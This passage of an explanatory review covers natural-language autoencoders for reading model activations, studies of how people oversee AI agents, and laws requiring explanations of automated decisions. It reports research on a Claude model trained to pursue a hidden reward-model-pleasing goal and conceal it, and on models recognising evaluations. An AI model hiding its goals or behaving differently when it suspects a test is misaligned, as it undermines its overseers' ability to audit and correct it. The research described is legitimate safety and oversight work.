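Flagging a transcript because of one description in 50 makes false alarms more likely. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently each time, it would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. False alarms should also occur in real use, so the researchers checked 50 internal coding sessions for comparison. They flagged two, both conversations about designing tests, and took this 4% as a rough noise level. Ten of the 16 evaluations had flag rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion.

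They also tried to raise and lower the model's awareness of being tested. Pushing its activations towards "this is a test" increased the number of flagged transcripts in all six evaluations tried, and pushing the other way reduced it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests lowered the number or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

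Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they doubt that it has to be a belief about being tested. The activations could instead represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. One description that was counted as awareness read "Consistent with swebench task format", and a model can recognise a format without concluding anything about its situation. The results of the pushing experiment are harder to explain by format, because the prompts stayed the same. But the pushing may have introduced an idea that the model didn't have before.

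The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the model expressed awareness in more transcripts than the measure flagged, apparently because the measure sampled only 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand and often missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it only to compare tests or conditions. A score of 16% doesn't mean that the model was 16% sure, or that it was aware in exactly 16% of cases.

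### Auditing agents with an autoencoder

The researchers also gave an autoencoder to an auditing agent and had it investigate the Claude model with the hidden goal of pleasing reward models. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models. With the autoencoder but no access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations. (These figures aren't comparable with the 13% from the 2025 study, which used a different auditor.)

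In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the autoencoder over the response, and found a description that called this a known reward model bias. The model had been trained to conceal this link between the habit and its cause. However, the autoencoder didn't help the agent find significantly more of the odd habits. It also didn't help when the agent could search only the early training data, where documents about the biases were easy to find.

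The researchers built the verbalizer from a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held what the model had learned about these biases. A description could therefore come partly from the verbalizer's weights instead of the activation. This matters little to an auditor who wants to find out what a model has learned, but more to someone explaining a single decision, because knowledge stored in the weights may have played no part in it.

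### Most claims lack support in the text

Autoencoder descriptions contain many confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the confabulation rate stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) measured the rate in four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models.

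They used a DeepSeek model for two separate checks. In one, it split each description into claims and compared them with the text the target model had read. In the other, it saw only the description and had to answer questions about that text, such as its topic or tense, or choose the true continuation from ten options:

| Autoencoder for | Claims without support | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation chosen |
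|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 79% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 85% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76% | 86% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 83% | 99% |

One example, from a Qwen autoencoder, shows how a description can be both unreliable and useful. The source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives the real name first as "Kristopher Ellis", then gives the surname as "Gellell" and finally the full name as "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but a reader would still learn that the text is about somebody's real name, and perhaps that the name ends in something like "-ell".

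Lek and colleagues also used Anthropic's method to train autoencoders for three open models. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful for answering questions, but unsupported claims and writing defects increased. This differs from the flat rate in Anthropic's models, possibly because the two teams used different models and judges.

The percentages in the table measure whether the text supports a claim, not whether the claim is true of the model's computation. The judge skipped both claims about hidden computation and predictions of what the model would write next. The judge is also automated, so its mistakes could affect the figures.

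A claim that the text doesn't support can be the most informative part of a description. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written entirely in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the prompt's only apparent hint of Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They suspected, and later confirmed, that the training data included prompts translated into English alongside replies left in their original language. A judge comparing the descriptions with the prompt would probably have marked the references to Russian as unsupported, even though they pointed to the real problem.

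### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that the training method checks the wrong thing, because a description succeeds if the reconstructor can tell which activation it refers to, even if the description is wrong about what that activation does.

A description might include the claims that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim might be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the reconstruction score. Researchers could distinguish between these descriptions by altering the activation and observing the model's behaviour, because each description implies different behaviour.

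Anthropic had found some evidence that reconstruction favours true claims. Deleting a true claim about the text usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim on a related subject also hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that reconstruction may reward closeness to the text, and that true claims may score best only because they tend to be the closest. The experiment tested only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing.

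*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested part of this argument on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each of two descriptions, and the description whose reconstruction was closer to the real activation won. The original description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions from other conversations, but only 60.2% of comparisons with versions of itself in which a single claim had been made false. The 95% confidence interval for the 60.2% figure is 47% to 73%, so that result could be due to chance.

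The reconstruction error depended more on wording than on whether the claims were true. On average, making one claim false increased the error by 0.06 degrees, whereas light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. In one conversation, the only change in the false version was from "trademark" to "copyright".

Denamganaï's test assumes that the original description is true. Lek and colleagues found no support for 93% of the claims they assessed from Anthropic's released autoencoder for the same Qwen model, so some of the test's comparisons may have been between two false claims. Even a perfect judge could do no better than chance on those. Like the other experiments, Denamganaï's covers only claims that anyone could check against the conversation.

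The warm start also introduces unknown biases, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, because its summaries are Claude's guesses about what another model might be processing. Reinforcement learning may not correct these biases. Lek and colleagues cite earlier findings that autoencoders with different starting summaries can reach similar reconstruction accuracy even when their descriptions differ in plausibility. In the same work, the claims in normally trained autoencoders' descriptions became less plausible during training. A high FVE is therefore weak evidence that the starting guesses were good or that training corrected the bad ones.

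### Reading for themes and checking elsewhere

Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes, not individual claims, and confirming findings by another method. Its tests on Opus 4.6 support the advice about themes. Claims about the general subject of a text were more often right than claims about names or quotations. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared only once.

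Repetition across tokens, like agreement among an oracle's answers, doesn't prove that a description is correct. If the warm start had taught the verbalizer to describe every complaint as a hostile dispute, "hostile" would appear at token after token, even for polite customers. The shop could check for this by comparing descriptions of polite and angry requests.

Independent checks are stronger evidence, and they worked well for the rigged tool and the Russian replies. Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are easier for ordinary behaviour than for the cases that matter most. Nobody can look up whether a model suspected a test, and outside an experiment there is no planted goal to compare with a description. Their objection is less of a problem for the shop, because if a description mentions a hostile customer, the engineers can test what it suggests by rerunning the request, and they don't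 need to trust the autoencoder to believe the result.

Researchers can also change the training. Lek and colleagues point out that the usual reward ignores some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description narrows this to left or right. Left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the description gets no extra reward.

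Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the description. If the blurred copy could be either "up" or "right", a description that rules out "up" now helps. The reward depends on how well the description helps remove the blur, summed over many levels of blurring. Flow-NLA produced a smaller share of unsupported claims than their own autoencoders trained in the usual way. The share fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland. The descriptions remained about as useful on average.

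This is a worthwhile improvement, but most of the claims still lacked support. The new reward also measures how well a description predicts an activation, so Šekrst and Geld's objection applies to it too. Lek and colleagues accept that the reward doesn't guarantee a true account of the computation.

### Would reading the transcript do as well?

Reading activations takes a lot of compute. At about 500 tokens per description, covering every token of a 10,000-token trace would produce five million tokens of text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. Training is also compute-intensive. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end AI chips. An autoencoder should justify this compute by revealing something that a model couldn't learn by reading the trace.

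Many of the favourable results don't test whether a model's activations reveal more than its text does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all the tasks they used to measure how informative the descriptions were. Lek and colleagues hid the text from the model that answered their questions, so its success shows what the descriptions contain but not what they add to the text. Denamganaï hasn't yet compared his judge with a monitor that reads the conversation. He points out that reading activations as well as the transcript can help a monitor only with questions the transcript doesn't answer.

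CHIVE, a benchmark that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2026, is a form of simulatability test that makes the more relevant comparison. According to Lek and colleagues, it measures whether tools such as autoencoders improve predictions of how a model would respond to a changed input, beyond what the original text alone allows.

For the disputed refund, an autoencoder would probably add little to the transcript. Anyone who reads the customer's message can see that she is angry and suggest rerunning the agent with a polite version. An autoencoder would be more useful if the agent had inferred something the message doesn't mention, for example if it had wrongly assumed that she returns goods every month. Neither the order record nor the policy would lead the engineers to test for that.

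## Do explanations and dashboards help people catch an agent's errors?

The shop's engineers can't rerun every refusal with a polite message. In daily use, a reviewer would more likely read the dashboard and the agent's stated reason, then approve or overturn the decision. Whether this catches errors depends on how people use explanations, which researchers have studied since long before AI agents existed.

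### Trust, understanding, agreement and accuracy

These studies measure four outcomes. Trust is how much people say they believe in the system. Understanding is how well they can find facts about its work or predict its output. Agreement is how often their final decision matches the system's, and accuracy is how often that decision is correct.

Agreement can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose the reviewer sees 100 refusals, of which 10 are wrong (the figures are invented):

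| | Without stated reasons | With stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals he overturns, out of 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Correct refusals he overturns, out of 90 | 5 | 2 |
| Agreement with the agent | 89% | 97% |
| Correct final decisions | 91% | 89% |

The reviewer now accepts nine of the ten wrong refusals instead of four. Accepting a system's output when it is wrong is called overreliance. A manager might still count the change as a success, because the reviewer would probably report more trust in the agent in a survey.

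Better understanding doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught people the patterns in a language model's failures. This helped them anticipate its errors, but the researchers saw no similar improvement in the joint accuracy of person and model. *AgentGUI* (2026) compared a new display with an existing agent dashboard by timing eight people as they looked up facts in agent traces. Lookup speed is different from catching errors, since a reviewer who quickly finds the order's age may still not notice that the refusal was unfair.

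### Explanations made people agree more, even with mistakes

The best-known experiments used earlier systems that made a single prediction or suggestion, which a person could accept or reject.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues ran studies with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the prediction.

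On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the most influential words reached 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. On book reviews, explaining the AI's choice helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because people found most of its mistakes there easy to spot.

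Showing people how a model works can also distract them from its mistakes. In four experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the model badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

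The formula showed where the error came from, but in three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers drew attention away from the odd apartment. When they added a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference essentially disappeared.

In the first experiment, people also reported more confidence in a simple, visible model than in a complex, hidden one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they did not follow the simple model's predictions more closely, so a survey of trust would have been a poor predictor of their behavior.

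### Making people think before they see the advice

The third apartment experiment was the exception. Participants priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model, and the visible formula did no detectable harm.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea with 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which required them to decide first, click to request the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it.

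| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong, participants got better at finding the right ingredient by 0.66 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, which suggests that participants who had to think first also rejected some good suggestions.

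People who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong ingredient choices. The benefit of the forcing designs was larger on average for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants also found these designs more complex, so a shop that chose its dashboard by asking reviewers which version they liked might choose the one with which they catch fewer errors.

### When is a check worth its cost?

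Accepting an agent's decision without checking it can be sensible, because checking takes time. A reviewer should check a decision if:

*p × L > c*

Here *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *L* is the cost of a wrong decision and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the shop $60 in complaints and lost business, and a thorough check takes six minutes, or $3 of the reviewer's time. Checking is worthwhile if more than 5% of refusals are wrong.

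The reviewer doesn't know the true error rate, so he acts on his impression of it. If the rate is really 10%, an explanation could affect his choice in several ways:

| Explanation | Error rate he perceives | Expected loss he perceives | Cost of checking | Does he check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $6.00 | $3.00 | Yes |
| Links each fact to its log entry | 10% | $6.00 | $0.50 | Yes, and more cheaply |
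| Sounds convincing | 2% | $1.20 | $3.00 | No |
| Has links and sounds convincing | 2% | $1.20 | $0.50 | Yes |

In the third row, the explanation only makes the decision look safer. He saves $3 on each refusal he doesn't check, but the shop loses $6 on average.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) for the finding that people verify an answer only when the effort is low enough. It also cites work by Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer.

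That second condition requires another term in the formula. If *d* is the chance that a check reveals an error when there is one, the reviewer should check if:

*p × d × L > c*

The links in the second row make it easy to confirm that the headphones were 41 days old, but this fact was never in doubt. If such a check exposes only one wrong refusal in 20, it is worth 0.10 × 0.05 × $60, or $0.30, which is less than its $0.50 cost. It may even do harm if the reviewer then thinks he has checked the decision.

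### What people miss in an agent's trace

Recent experiments with agents suggest that displays can make their work easier to check while also giving people false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology firm.

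In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

In the second study, the researchers tested three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognized wrong answers in 39% of cases with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited text and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, so these rates are only roughly comparable. Several participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

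The third study compared the standard trace with a new display that linked the checklist to the trace:

| | Standard trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With only 12 participants, the differences in accuracy and time could be due to chance. The rise in misplaced confidence was larger, at 0.85 standard deviations, but its size is also very uncertain. One likely cause is that the checklist repeated the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly reported that the agent had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Participants also tended to check parts with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

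A simpler presentation may work better for short reasoning texts. Lim and colleagues had 50 people look for planted errors in reasoning that GPT-5 wrote in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the correct texts. With the most popular format, in which GPT-5 stated a plan before carrying it out, they located 57.1% of the errors and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the correct texts.

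The samples were small, and the paper reports no significance tests for these differences. The two false alarm rates are consistent with two and five mistakes in 26 judgements. The texts averaged about four steps, far fewer than many agent traces have. Plain reasoning also received the highest reliance ratings, so more trust doesn't always go with worse checking.

### Confident reviewers missed most of the hidden defects

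In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent, which they supervised as it worked. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automated checks didn't reveal. Participants were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that gap may be the time it took to fix the code, so the gap doesn't show that slower checking alone would have caught more defects.

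Skill in the task mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who didn't. By analogy, the shop should choose a reviewer who knows its refund policy well, even if he has never used an agent.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they caught a defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. Keyboard activity was therefore a misleading sign of care, and a manager who judged reviewers by clicks or cases per hour might reward those who read the least.

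### Rare errors and long queues

When an agent is usually right, its reviewer sees long runs of correct decisions, and the coding study gives some evidence that this reduces attention. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from six people, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how hard each task was.

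Four of the six tasks in that study contained a defect, whereas a shop's error rate might be one in 200. A reviewer who works six hours a day at six minutes per case checks 60 cases. If he picks them at random, he will see an error about once every three days, and he may not recognise it.

Alerts can direct him to riskier cases, but only if there aren't too many alerts. If the dashboard raises 360 a day, he has one minute for each. The shop could rank them by *p × L* and have him check as many as he can do properly. It should also keep some of his time for random checks, because alerts cover only the problems someone thought of. If he checks 300 random refusals thoroughly and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, provided his checks would have revealed any errors.

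The apartment experiment shows that a warning can work, but the warning appeared on only two of the eight apartments in the test and was justified both times. None of the experiments described here varied the number of alerts, so the shop can't use them to work out how many are too many.

### Designing the display

The evidence behind common design advice varies a good deal:

| Advice | Basis | Main weakness |
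|---|---|---|
| Have reviewers decide before they see the agent's decision | Experiments by Buçinca and colleagues and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Earlier systems, and no clear gain in overall accuracy |
| Warn reviewers about unusual cases | Experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Few warnings, all justified |
| Show plain steps before elaborate plans | Experiment by Lim and colleagues | Short texts and few judgements |
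| List the agent's assumptions | Requests from participants, and small studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | No clear gain in accuracy |
| Limit the number of alerts | Arithmetic and opinion | No test of different alert volumes |
| Give each type of user a different view | Opinion | No comparison between types of user |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue for fitting the approach to the user. They point out that a regulator who wants to know why someone was denied a loan may need a different approach from a manager who uses the model to make a business decision. For the shop, that could mean three views of the same records.

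The reviewer, who operates the system day to day, would first see the request, the order and the policy, with anything unusual marked. He would record his own decision before seeing the agent's. This takes longer, so the shop might reserve it for expensive or discretionary cases.

An auditor needs to examine many cases, because a single refusal that fits the policy reveals little. The most useful display might compare refusal rates for angry and polite versions of the same requests, with links to the original traces so the auditor can check how the shop ran the test.

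The customer sees only her own case, but she may know things the records don't contain, such as when the headphones broke. She would probably benefit most from a short list of the facts and rules the agent relied on, a clear statement that the decision was discretionary, and a way to correct a mistake or ask a person to reconsider.

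## What explanations does the law require, and can agents supply them?

Most laws that give people a right to an explanation probably don't cover a decision as minor as refusing a refund on headphones, but refusing credit is serious enough to trigger them. Suppose the invented shop also lets customers pay in instalments, and an agent much like the refund agent decides who qualifies.

One customer's debts come to 38% of her yearly income. The shop's policy refuses anyone above 45% and leaves every other application to the agent's discretion. The agent checks her income and debts, reads the policy and refuses, giving the reason "debts too high relative to income". Both figures are correct. But when the engineers rerun her application, her curt message turns out to matter far more than her debts:

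| Version of the application | Refusals in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 40 |
| Debts lowered to 20% of income | 38 |
| Message reworded politely | 15 |

Whether the shop has broken the law depends on where the customer lives and on what the law means by a reason.

### A €10 phone contract in Vienna

In the European Union, the main right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone and that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also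 ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that a trade secret protected the rest. But the score it disclosed to her suggested very good credit.

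The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from giving one. The press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which doesn't bind the Court, adds that the person should be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

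The Court also suggested that the Austrian court could find an explanation sufficient if it told the woman how far different personal data would have changed the result. The engineers' reruns provide this kind of information. The shop could tell its customer that the agent would probably have refused her even with debts at 20% of her income, which is true and shows that the agent's stated reason is misleading.

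The Austrian court had also asked whether a person must be able to check that the decision was based on the information she received. It warned that companies could otherwise provide false information, which would make the right useless. A court-appointed expert proposed disclosing the formula, the woman's value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached the result behind the refusal, if that result differed from the one it had sent her. It did not adopt the expert's list or create a separate right to verify the explanation.

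Companies can't rely on trade secrecy to avoid the duty altogether. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person who asked for the explanation can see. This could matter for agents because some developers withhold their models' raw reasoning text. The judgment doesn't settle what a lender must do if the developer has never given the lender that text.

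It also leaves open what "actually applied" means for a language model. Dun & Bradstreet could look up its own scoring rule. The shop can look up its credit policy and the agent's instructions, but neither includes a rule penalising curt customers. A court could treat the policy as the principle applied, or it could require the shop to disclose an unintended influence as well as the policy.

Article 22 may still apply to the shop even if an employee approves each refusal. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the CJEU's 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which treated a credit score as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer someone a contract. Similar reasoning could apply when an employee nearly always accepts the agent's recommendation, but SCHUFA was about a score that one company supplied to another,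 not a recommendation within a single company.

### Logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties to keep records. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. As adopted in 2024, three of its articles cover logs for "high-risk" systems:

- Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
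- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
- Article 26 requires the deployer to do the same. For many uses, it must also inform people that a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

These articles concern events rather than motives, so an agent's log could meet them by accurately recording the agent's inputs, tool calls and results, even without any reasoning text.

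The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

If a provider lawfully puts a credit agent on the EU market before the December 2027 date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Developers often replace the language model inside an agent, and the Omnibus doesn't specify whether that counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

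### The AI Act's own right to an explanation

Article 86, as reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on the output of most Annex III systems. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

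Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require software to have made the decision alone. It could therefore help a customer whose application an employee refused after reading the agent's recommendation. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists its exceptions, including one for cases where other EU law already provides the right, so a customer who is entitled to an explanation under the GDPR may not be able to use Article 86. AlgoSoc argues that the new right may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. The European consumer organisation BEUC expects more of it, arguing in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively.

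It is unclear when people can start using this right. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, while a customer could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III, which already lists credit assessment. The exemption for older systems raises a similar problem, because its wording seems to cover the whole Act, not just the logging duties.

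### Specific reasons from American lenders

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It can't simply cite its internal policy or a failing credit score.

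The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A reason such as "debts relative to income" could therefore be detailed enough if it is accurate.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had published two circulars that applied these rules to algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered lenders that use complex algorithms. According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, lenders still had to notify applicants under the circular when AI played any part in a credit decision. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to pick a reason from the regulation's sample forms if it didn't accurately reflect the principal reason for the refusal.

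The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. The bureau's notice said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), but both circulars are still on the withdrawn list.

The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. But lenders can no longer use the circulars to learn the bureau's current position on AI, and judges don't have to agree with them.

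The commentary's wording also leaves room for argument about agents. The shop's agent looked up the customer's debts and mentioned them in its reasoning, so in one sense it considered them. But it would be hard to call debts the *principal* reason for the refusal when cutting them almost in half made no clear difference.

### California's access right

California's rules on automated decision-making are broader. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)* gives their effective date as 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the automated decision-making requirements.

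According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the rules cover significant decisions about employment, finance, housing and education. People can opt out in some contexts, and can ask how a business used an automated system to make a decision about them. The business then has to explain the system's logic and how it used the output.

This right may be narrower for credit, because California's privacy law exempts personal information subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers much of the customer data that lenders hold. A refused borrower may therefore learn more from the specific reasons that federal law requires lenders to give.

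### Explaining a process or an outcome

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes between process-based and outcome-based explanations in *What goes into an explanation?* A process-based explanation shows that an organisation followed good practice when designing and using its AI system, while an outcome-based explanation clarifies the result of a particular decision in plain language.

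The shop could give a good process-based explanation by describing its tests, its staff training and how customers can ask for a human review. None of this would explain why the agent refused the customer. An organisation can have excellent procedures, show every step of them on its dashboard and still make a bad decision.

The ICO's advice is guidance, not a separate law, and much of it refers to rules that Parliament has since changed in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The distinction is still helpful for comparing the duties in other countries:

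| Duty | Who owes it, and to whom | When | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that controls the data, to the person | On request | The logic actually applied to that person's data |
| AI Act Article 12 | The provider, to regulators | From December 2027 for credit | The system's ability to keep a record |
| AI Act Articles 19 and 26 | The provider and deployer, to regulators | From December 2027 for credit, with logs kept for at least six months | The record |
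| AI Act Article 86 | The deployer, to the affected person | On request, with a disputed starting date | The system's role and the main elements of one decision |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The lender, to the applicant | Normally within 30 days, or on a later request | The principal reasons for one decision |
| California's access right | The business, to the consumer | On request, by January 2027 for existing uses | The logic and how the business used the output |

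### Which duties could the credit agent meet?

A complete trace would do much to meet the AI Act's logging duties. It would also help with the GDPR and California rights, because it shows what information the agent received, though not which information affected the decision.

A stated reason could provide the plain language that several of these laws require. If the shop's policy dictated the result, the stated reason would also be adequate evidence of the actual one. For example, if another customer's debts came to 50% of his income, the shop could show that it refuses everyone above 45%. It wouldn't need to know whether the agent had also counted his message against him, because the shop would have refused him anyway.

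The customer at 38% is different because the policy allowed the agent to approve her. If the shop sends her the debt reason without testing it, the reason could be inaccurate under Regulation B and fail to meet the GDPR's requirement to explain the principles actually applied. The reason might satisfy Article 86 if a court reads "main elements" as the official grounds for the decision, but not if the court requires the elements that changed the result.

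An explainer agent that only rewrites the trace doesn't solve this problem. The ICO tells organisations to ask whether their "supplementary explanation tools" provide meaningful and accurate information about the system's underlying logic. A more fluent version of the debt reason would not provide that information.

The ICO's guidance on fairness goes further and suggests showing people that the organisation did not treat them differently from others like them. To show this, the shop would need to compare similar applications or run matched tests, as it did with the polite message.

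### Does the law want a justification or a cause?

One view is that the law requires an organisation to justify its decision, not to describe what happened inside a model. The ICO says the primary aim of an explanation is "justifying a particular result" to the person it affects. On this view, the shop is responsible for the refusal and must defend it on lawful grounds that fit the facts. The customer can then dispute the figures, argue that 38% is reasonable or ask a person to decide again.

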